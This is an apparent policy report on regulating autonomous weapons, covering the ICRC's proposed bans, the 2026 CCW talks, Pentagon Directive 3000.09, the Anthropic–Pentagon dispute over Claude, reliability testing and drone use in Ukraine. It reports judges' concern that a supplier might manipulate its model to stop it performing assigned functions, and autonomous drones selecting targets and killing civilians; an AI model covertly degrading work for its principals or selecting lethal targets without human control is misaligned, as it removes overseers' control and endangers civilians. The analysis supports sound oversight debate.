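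Most armed groups depend on weapons mass-produced by states and their suppliers, and a ban could keep ready-made drones that hunt people out of arsenals and export catalogues. Sceptics argue that it would disarm only the law-abiding, because a treaty between states would not bind a criminal gang and anyone can buy the camera and computer such a drone needs. The number of mine victims fell greatly after most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, even though mines are easy to improvise and the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban.

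The ban on mines also shows how such a promise can fail. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they wanted mines for their own borders. The ICRC itself blames the survival of mines on military powers that will not give them up before their likely enemies do.

The ICRC's preferred precedent is the ban on lasers designed to blind people. States banned them in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, so no government had to scrap a weapon its soldiers relied on. The ICRC says armies still use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people, and that there is time to ban those that target people before they are used. That time may be running out, because if Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi's account of a Ukrainian trial two years ago is true, drones acting on their own have already killed soldiers.

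### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

The ICRC and many states favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain, and those designed or used to attack people. The second would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, in places without civilians, and with limits on their operating time, area and number of strikes. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off, or they would need a reliable way to destroy or disable themselves.

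| Weapon | Who picks the target | Status under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A warship's missile defence in automatic mode | The machine, while the crew watches | Legal within limits |
| A drone with terminal guidance | The pilot | Outside the new rules |
| A drone that hunts people | The machine | Illegal |

Naval missile defence would easily meet these limits because an incoming missile is a military objective by nature, the open sea has few civilians, and the crew can stop the system. Navies could keep the systems they have used since the 1980s, but would need tighter limits when using them in a busy shipping lane or near an airport.

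Terminal guidance falls outside the ICRC's definition because the software only locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. Ordinary law still applies, including the duty to call off an attack when feasible. A small software change could bring the drone under the treaty. If the new software let the drone attack a similar-looking truck after losing sight of the chosen one behind a building, the machine would have selected the target.

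The ICRC would ban the third drone by forbidding any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording taken from the law on mines. The ban would apply however accurate the drone was, and whether or not the people it found were soldiers. A weapon that attacks fuel tanks at petrol stations would not fall under this clause, but it would violate the second tier's rules because a civilian fuel tank is not military by nature and there are people nearby.

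Under these limits, an army could keep nearly all the automation described earlier for surveillance, navigation and air defence, but it would have to give up autonomous attacks on infantry and on requisitioned civilian vehicles, which make up much of the traffic behind a front. That is a substantial loss for a country outnumbered on the ground, and it explains why the limit on targets has met more resistance than the general principle of human control.

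### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 members. The CCW regulates each kind of weapon through a separate protocol, which binds only the states that join it. CCW members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a set of "elements" for a future text. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site, reports that they include responsible human command, suitable limits on targets, time and area, a way to deactivate weapons where feasible, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequately checking it. The elements also establish that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But the experts left out a ban on attacking people and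 removed an earlier clause limiting autonomous attacks to military objectives by nature. According to the ICRC, the result mostly restates existing law.

Members then met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do next. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The table shows the main proposals and the outcome, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

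| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise in the conference papers | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted text | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

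The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It saw no demonstrated need for new legal limits and held that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. Russia also considers existing law sufficient and has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

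The American point about flexibility has some merit, because a treaty that named particular sensors or kinds of AI would soon be out of date. The two-tier proposal mostly avoids this problem by regulating what a weapon attacks and where. The claim that existing law is enough is weaker, because governments that all accept the principles of distinction and proportionality still disagree about what those principles forbid an autonomous weapon to do. Such disagreement is the usual reason for writing a more specific rule.

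*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal's wording weakened. Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day, and its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By Friday afternoon the proposed "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled many of those present. That night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

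The members finally instructed the experts "to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will meet on March 1–5 and from August 30 to September 3, 2027, and their chair will brief the member states in November. In 2028 the experts are to recommend in a report whether the text should become a binding protocol. Because they too work by consensus, Russia or the United States can block that recommendation. The next full review of the convention is due in 2031.

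*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome of the talks "a significant step forward". The step is small, because the experts' task has changed only from collecting elements for a text to writing the text itself. Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

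### China, Israel and Ukraine

On October 29, less than three weeks before the conference, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW's members to move to negotiations. Israel, the United States, Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

China's support for a ban is narrower than it sounds. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to learn by themselves beyond what people expect. Few generals would want such a weapon. If a weapon had to have all five characteristics to be illegal, adding an off switch would make it lawful, so a treaty on those terms would still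 allow autonomous drones that hunt people.

Israel has long held that existing law is adequate. It also has more to lose from new limits than most states, because its industry has been making loitering munitions that find their own targets since the 1980s.

Ukraine is important in drone warfare but has said relatively little about a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists it with China, Israel, Russia, the United States and others that wanted the talks to cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons. Many other states wanted to drop the word because existing law does not classify weapons by how deadly they are, and because autonomous weapons can also injure people and destroy property. Ukraine's defence ministry already requires a person to verify targets. The government can suspend that rule whenever it chooses, which would be harder to do with a treaty.

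### Other routes

Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The General Assembly can also start talks by majority vote. Either route would avoid the Russian and American veto, but neither could make those countries join. Nihon Jiji Shimbun argues that a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would limit Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. Campaigners hope that a strong norm would influence even states outside the treaty, as the ban on mines did for some years.

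Governments have found it easier to make non-binding promises. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than fifty states have since endorsed. They commit to giving such systems well-defined uses, testing them, training the people who operate them, and remaining able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The declaration does not rule out any kind of weapon. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

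The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023, but the summits have lost support among the great powers. Both the United States and China endorsed the first statement, in The Hague. China declined to endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. Neither country signed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and only 35 of the 85 governments present did. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute, still recommends voluntary national and bilateral measures where a treaty is not feasible. Governments can adopt such measures quickly, though they can also abandon them just as quickly.

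### Checking a software setting

The only difference between a drone that waits for a pilot's approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting, so Scharre expects automation to be much harder to detect than missile silos.

Inspecting drone depots would not solve the problem. If one drone in twenty had a banned setting, inspectors who could read the software and examined 60 drones at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one with the setting. But the army could load the setting onto the whole fleet after they left. An inspection of software may therefore be useless a month later, while an inspection of missile silos would still be informative because silos take months to build.

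States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already check whether each new weapon is legal. The ICRC argues that they must repeat this review whenever a software change affects how a weapon selects or attacks its targets. In a war where developers retrain their models every few weeks, that could mean a new review each time. But each state reviews its own weapons and need not show the results to anyone.

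In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check individual attacks. Each weapon system would record what its operator saw and the order the operator gave. The army would keep these files secret but immediately pass on a short code computed from each one. If anyone later questioned an attack, investigators could demand the file and recompute the code. A mismatch would show that the recording had been altered. The check would not detect a recording that was false from the start or a drone that never made one, and investigators would first have to learn of the attack.

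Wreckage can supply some of what the official records leave out. In Zaporizhzhia, the missing antennas and the recovered code both pointed to autonomy. This kind of evidence works best for weapons built to be autonomous. If a drone has both a radio and an autonomous mode, its wreck may not show which was in use. Finding a model that recognises people is also ambiguous evidence, since a drone needs the same ability to avoid them.

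Proposed limits on where autonomous weapons may strike and what they may target are easier to enforce than a general requirement of human control, because outsiders can more easily check compliance. News reports and satellite images can often show whether a strike took place in a town or whether its target was a tank, but they can rarely show whether a person or the weapon selected the target. However, these limits do less to regulate how the attacker decides to strike.

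States banned blinding lasers without any system of inspection, and the ban has held, but a secret stock of such lasers would hardly change the course of a war. Because a secret ability to switch a million drones to full autonomy might do so, even an army that intends to obey a treaty limiting autonomous weapons has a reason to keep the software ready.

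## The case for keeping human approval until the systems are reliable

Some people who expect armies to need autonomous weapons still want a person to approve attacks until tests show that the software can do the job. If the evidence were good enough, they might eventually accept autonomous weapons that attack soldiers, which the ICRC would not. But they want that evidence first, unlike Hegseth. Steckler holds a version of this view. He wants the American military to adopt AI faster but would modernise testing and oversight instead of cutting them, partly because soldiers won't use a system they distrust. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is also fairly close to this view.

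### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued that rule in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. It is meant to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. Its list of possible causes, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, coding errors, lost communications and enemy hacking.

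The policy's central requirement is that the people using a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every attack. A commander who decides where, when and against what kind of target to release a drone has exercised judgement, even if nobody sees the target before the drone hits it. Steckler calls the policy "loose by design". Other governments prefer stronger wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, and British policy uses the same phrase but adds that human involvement should suit the context.

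The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires developers to show through testing that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask for instructions. If a semi-autonomous drone loses its radio link, it may continue towards the target a person chose but may not choose another. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before troops receive them. Supervised defences for ships and bases are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent.

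The directive requires "sufficient confidence" in a weapon but doesn't give a number. It also leaves officials to decide what level of human judgement is appropriate for each weapon, and they do so in private. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the directive ensures any autonomous weapons are built "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law", but would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the reviews are.

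### The update due in September 2026

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on June 5, 2026. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Hegseth had until September 3 to complete it and must review the directive every year after that. The update was still pending when Steckler wrote in August. It is unclear whether Hegseth has since issued it, and so whether the requirement for human judgement has changed.

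Trump's memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, "steerable" and "controllable", and commanders remain accountable for how they use it. Controllable means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed", which is closer to having a human on the loop than in it. Hegseth could satisfy the memorandum and still let weapons attack without a human approving each attack.

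Others wanted the update to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike them should itself count as a weapon system. That change would bring systems like Maven under the directive's tests and reviews and close much of the gap left by rules that cover only the drone. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would prevent enemies from manipulating hastily adopted weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops. He also asked whether adversaries might exploit such incidents to turn allied countries against hosting American forces. Congress could settle some of this by law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on one attempt, which had reached a Senate panel by July.

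### Anthropic refuses unrestricted use

The most public argument about reliability began with a $200 million agreement that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. The American military had started using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

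In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), following the court's account, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the new terms. Amodei refused on February 26.

Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. But he also wrote that "frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American soldiers and civilians. Transformer considers the worry serious because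 nobody had trained or tested these models on battlefield data in the way that Waymo had trained and tested its cars on the roads they use, so a model that writes excellent code could still sometimes fail to recognise a child.

A drone can choose its own targets with only a small detector, so the Pentagon could build autonomous weapons even if his refusal kept Claude out of them.

### The designation and OpenAI's agreement

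On February 27, Hegseth publicly ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude a company whose products might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, writing that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor.

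Hours after Hegseth's announcement on February 27, OpenAI revealed its own agreement with the Pentagon. It included a similar promise, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", which the company planned to enforce partly by keeping its models in the cloud. OpenAI also promised human control of important decisions "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack, so this second promise adds little protection. Unless the contract fixes the directive's 2023 wording, the Pentagon could weaken the promise further by loosening the directive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions" about how the Pentagon uses the technology.

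The Pentagon's argument is largely about who should make those decisions. Under Trump's June memorandum, no company may have the ability to disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system the armed forces rely on. Soldiers, he wrote, need "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most". As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

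This is a reasonable concern. A commander whose software stops working mid-battle because its supplier disapproves of the mission could lose soldiers, and voters can't remove the head of a technology company. A supplier can also reasonably refuse to sell a product for a job it thinks the product will do badly. If the two sides could not agree, the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. The lawsuits were about the further step of declaring Anthropic a risk and keeping it out of other companies' military work.

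### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The United States was at war, and the judges thought the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers.

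At an appeals court hearing in May on the US supply-risk label for Anthropic, two of the three judges questioned the reliability of the company's model, Claude. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both meant this as support for letting the Pentagon exclude Claude, while the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". The inner workings of rival models are no easier to understand, though, so Katsas's and Rao's concerns are also a reason for caution about putting any of these models in charge of a weapon.

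In August a judge in California found one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk to be unlawful retaliation against the company, according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 the court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". Katsas also held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

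On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably grant it, since it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

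Suppliers therefore have little power to insist on human approval. A company that reserves the right to block a military use risks losing its contracts, and the court in Washington has left the judgement about risk to the Pentagon. If weapons are to be tested for reliability before they operate without human approval, the Pentagon or Congress will have to require it.

### What testing involves

Engineers first check whether a weapon meets its specifications, usually in simulations and on test ranges. Ordinary soldiers then try it in the field. American law requires these field tests to be done "under realistic combat conditions", because a system that works for its designers may fail when a tired young soldier uses it. Steckler cites a study by RAND, an American research institute, which found that testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent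 for guided weapons.

The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for reconnaissance and targeting, shows how long it can take to make a system reliable even when the need is urgent. The US Navy received an urgent request for such an aircraft in 2011 and gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012. The helicopter flew a year later, but developers and testers worked on it for another six years before the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019. A series of accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

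Without all this testing, crews would have discovered more of the helicopter's faults during operations, although advocates of speed can point out that the Navy still did not want to keep it.

THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles, shows how rushing can cause delay. Lockheed won the contract in 1992 and began tests in 1995, but the tests failed for years. The company told Congress that it had hurried development and neglected quality control. The Army did not get its first working system until 2008. THAAD also failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020, so a weapon that has passed its tests can fail when its software changes. This risk matters more for weapons that developers retrain every few weeks.

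In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. The armed services still run their own tests, but the office checks their work independently. Two of its former directors warned that troops could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". The Pentagon made these cuts just before it began pushing for the kind of weapon that most needs testing. The June 2026 memorandum calls for "rigorous" testing and a new AI test range, but replacing experienced testers takes time.

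### How many trials are enough

Suppose the Pentagon wants to be 95 percent confident that a drone attacks the wrong target less than 1 percent of the time. Testers run trials and count the mistakes. If the true error rate were exactly 1 percent, the drone would get any one trial right with a probability of 0.99, and n trials in a row with a probability of 0.99^n. The testers need enough trials for an unbroken run of successes to be unlikely, with a probability of 5 percent or less, for a drone that bad:

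0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials without a mistake. For an error rate below 0.1 percent, the same calculation gives 2,995. Statisticians estimate these numbers with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the error rate. A standard ten times stricter requires about ten times as many trials, and one mistake raises the number required by more than half.

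| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The test can also reject systems that meet the limit. A drone with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without a mistake. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need an error rate of about 0.035 percent.

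Tests of this size are affordable for small drones. At $3,000 each, the price the Pentagon hopes to pay, 2,995 drones would cost about $9 million, and testers can reuse a drone many times if it carries no explosive. But a single THAAD interceptor costs more than $10 million, so 299 live shots would cost over $3 billion, not including the targets. Testers of such weapons have to rely heavily on simulations, whose accuracy is limited by what their designers know about the enemy.

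The trials also have to include situations where the mistake being measured could happen. A flight over an empty field can't show how often a drone attacks civilians. If civilians appear in one trial in twenty, getting 299 useful trials takes nearly 6,000 flights. The trials must also differ from one another, because flying past the same ten trucks 30 times each gives much less information than 300 different encounters.

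### An enemy who changes the test

All these figures hold only if combat resembles the trials, and the enemy has a strong incentive to make it different. Suppose a drone has passed its 299 trials and its true error rate under trial conditions is 1 percent. The enemy then introduces a new decoy that appears in a tenth of encounters and causes a mistake in half of them. The error rate rises to 0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 50 percent, or 5.9 percent, even though the software hasn't changed.

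If developers retrain the model to recognise the decoy, the old trials no longer prove much about the new model. Repeating 299 trials after every update, let alone 2,995, would be slow if an army updated its software weekly. Testers can reuse recorded video to catch many faults quickly. They can also use a red team, a group that plays the enemy and looks for ways to deceive the weapon. A red team finds weaknesses that random trials would miss, but its results don't give a clear error rate, because the team chooses the hardest cases.

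Testers should compare drones with human pilots by measuring how often pilots get the same trials wrong. Nobody demands 2,995 perfect trials from a pilot, and a drone that made fewer mistakes than pilots do would save lives even if it failed this test. But unlike a group of pilots, ten thousand drones with the same model share the same blind spots, so a trick that works on one works on all of them until somebody changes the software. At that scale, even a 0.1 percent error rate means ten wrong targets for every 10,000 attacks.

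### When fast fielding is safer

Testing and approving an unmanned system in Ukraine used to take one to two years and now takes as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit did not worry about equipment failing at the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

Fielding these drones before they are fully reliable works because most are cheap and a person chooses the target. When one fails, the army usually loses a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and one chance to hit a truck, and the pilot knows within minutes. Waiting would do more harm. Steckler notes that for a country fighting for its survival, fielding a weapon too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early.

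Suppose a new automatic gun that shoots down drones would save ten soldiers a month but kill one friendly soldier a month by mistake. Delaying its use for six months of testing would lead to a net loss of 54 lives. But if the gun killed 12 people a month by mistake, it would be worse than having no gun, and the army can't know which kind it has until it tests it. Two weeks of tests would lead to a net loss of four or five lives if the gun was good, and would probably reveal whether it was terrible. So even an army in a desperate position should do some testing, but it shouldn't wait for certainty.

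This gives some support to the Pentagon's impatience about defences against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that in October 2026 a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not put up with "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat was moving fast. A weapon that shoots at drones over a military base has a narrow task, and its crew can switch it off. The argument is much weaker for a drone that searches for people or vehicles behind enemy lines. The people it kills by mistake may be civilians who had no say in the risk, and the army that sent it may never hear about them. Soldiers who choose a weapon have less reason to stop using it when they don't suffer from its failures.

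A Ukrainian unit would lose a great deal if it had to wait two years for terminal guidance. It would lose less by keeping human approval and waiting two years for full autonomy, because with terminal guidance it could still attack, though it would need a pilot for each drone and would lose some targets to jamming. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which Steckler takes as a sign that people still outperform the available autonomous systems and that armies tolerate unreliability less when nobody is there to correct it.

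Human approval can also help an army gather the evidence it needs. On each flight, the software could record which target it would have attacked while the pilot made the real decision. Analysts could then examine the disagreements. An army flying thousands of drones a day could quickly collect 2,995 comparisons under real jamming and against the enemy's latest decoys. The pilots would sometimes be wrong, especially if automation bias led them to follow the software, so analysts would need to check a sample of the agreements too. Analysts would also learn little about places where pilots rarely fly. An army could start by allowing autonomous attacks only in conditions where the software's record was good, such as on tanks in an evacuated area, and restore human approval whenever the software or the enemy's methods changed.

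## What autonomy has changed in combat so far

How much an army loses by keeping human approval depends on how much full autonomy would add in combat. Advocates of automation often treat three claims as one: that drones have become important in war, that AI guidance makes them much more effective, and that armies need drones that choose their own targets. The war in Ukraine strongly supports the first claim and gives fairly good support to the second, but it has so far produced little evidence about the third.

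### How much of the fighting drones do

*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports Mykhailo Fedorov's claim that drones now carry out more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Fedorov is launching a defence-technology company, so an independent count would be better, but a very high share is plausible. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian unmanned systems, estimated that Ukraine used about 1.5 million drones in 2024 and Russia perhaps as many as 4 million. Russia had begun the full-scale invasion with about 2,000. Bendett added that drones are replacing artillery shells where shells are scarce.

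Drones' share of strikes measures the number of attacks, not their effects. A small bomb dropped on an empty dugout counts the same as a missile that destroys a bridge. The figure also covers every kind of drone, and Steckler found in August 2026 that the vast majority were far from autonomous. All of them still needed at least one pilot, and many needed a whole crew.

### What terminal guidance adds

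Most attacks by small drones fail. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that a typical FPV mission succeeds 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even very skilled pilots usually manage only 30 to 50 percent. The video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle hard to hit. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment by blocking radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot can lock on to the target from outside that range, and the drone then steers itself.

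CSIS reports that such guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Politicians and journalists have widely repeated these figures, which come from interviews. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, but some of those companies sell guidance systems. CSIS describes no controlled comparison, such as the same units flying similar missions with and without the software. Part of the difference could therefore come from better crews receiving the new modules first, or from crews saving them for easier targets.

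The interviewees may also have based the higher rate only on flights in which the pilot found a target and locked on, leaving out drones that crashed or lost their signal on the way. If, for example, 60 percent of drones got as far as a lock and 75 percent of those succeeded, the success rate for all launches would be 45 percent, well below 75 percent but still three times the unaided rate.

The study does not formally define "success". Operators expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", meaning that it will probably hit a tank or trench but not necessarily the weakest point, whereas a good pilot can aim for thin armour. If, hypothetically, 60 percent of unaided hits and 40 percent of guided hits destroyed the vehicle, raising the success rate from 15 to 75 percent would multiply the vehicles destroyed per drone by 3.3 rather than five.

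Autonomy still seems to greatly reduce the number of drones needed. If each drone succeeds with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones on average for each success. That is five to ten drones at a success rate of 10 to 20 percent, and fewer than one and a half at 70 to 80 percent. Ukrainian units gave CSIS similar figures, saying they often use one or two guided drones on a target that used to take eight or nine.

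The cost depends on the price of the guidance module. The Fourth Law's module cost $50 to $100 in March 2025, according to CSIS, while Steckler gives $300 for the same company's product in 2026. The two figures may refer to different versions. The table is based on an assumed drone price of $500, which is within CSIS's range of $200 to $1,000 for FPV drones.

| Drone | Success rate | Drones per success | Cost per success |
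|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, typical pilot | 15 percent | 6.7 | $3,333 |
| No guidance, excellent pilot | 50 percent | 2 | $1,000 |
| Guidance at $50 | 75 percent | 1.3 | $733 |
| Guidance at $300 | 75 percent | 1.3 | $1,067 |

The module would be worth buying at any price below $2,000 for a typical pilot, but the limit for an excellent one is $250, so the more expensive module doesn't quite pay for itself in that case. But excellent pilots are rare. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a new FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, while learning the automated modes takes a day at most. Guidance is therefore most valuable to an army that has plenty of drones and too few good pilots.

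### How many drones have guidance

Neither army seems to have published how many of its drones had terminal guidance by late 2026. The last firm number is the 10,000 such drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024, about half a percent of that year's total. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study and once advised the Ukrainian government, warned that the true figure might be much higher. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, she estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, but it is not clear whether Ukraine achieved this.

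Later reports suggest rapid growth in the use of AI guidance. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that guidance spread to FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and to fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones in 2026. Ukraine builds tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, and since the spring of 2026 they have been hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 240 km behind the front. In October, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's guided drone, whose software takes over for the last 500 metres.

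Giving guidance to a million drones could triple Ukraine's killing power, though Breaking Defense calculated that the increase would easily be twelvefold. Two million drones with a 15 percent success rate achieve 300,000 successes. If half of them improve to 75 percent, the total rises to 900,000. Even this gain assumes that Ukraine could find 900,000 targets worth attacking, and the Russian army would try to expose fewer.

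### When the drone chooses the target

In 2026 some Russian drones probably chose their own targets in combat. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported many AI-enabled Molniyas, the same cheap fixed-wing type, over the city three days before the deaths at the petrol station there. Bondar, quoted in The Insider, called the petrol station strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. She has also written that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous system in combat, according to The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*.

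Ukraine's practice is harder to establish. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (Найдьонова, 2026) reports that in March Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described using Bumblebee drones that can work with or without a pilot, but this doesn't show that the brigade has let them select targets. The Fourth Law's staff told NPR that people choose the targets for its drones. Meduza reports that both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to steer drones to targets that an operator had already picked.

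There don't seem to be any published success rates for drones that choose their own targets, and what is known about the Russian ones is unfavorable. The drone that killed three people missed the propane tanks it was supposed to find. Ukrainian officials told the New York Times that some of the other AI-equipped drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

Full autonomy has limited room to raise each drone's success rate. If terminal guidance already achieves 75 percent, a perfect drone would succeed only a third more often, whereas guidance itself brought a fivefold gain. The room for improvement is larger if the CSIS figures leave out drones that lost their signal before anyone could lock on. If the true rate for all launches were 45 percent, a perfect drone would slightly more than double the number of successes. No drone is perfect, though, and one that selects its own targets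 can also fail by choosing the wrong one.

A bigger gain could come from saving labour. Full autonomy would let a team launch a second drone while the first was still searching, but people would still have to carry, charge, arm and launch the drones. If software replaces the pilot in a team of three that sends one drone at a time, two people can do the work of three, a gain of 50% per soldier. The gain is larger only if the team can prepare drones faster than a pilot can fly them. Steckler reports that even catapults are scarce in Ukraine, and that those for medium and larger drones reliably break after about 20 launches.

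### Assaults without infantry

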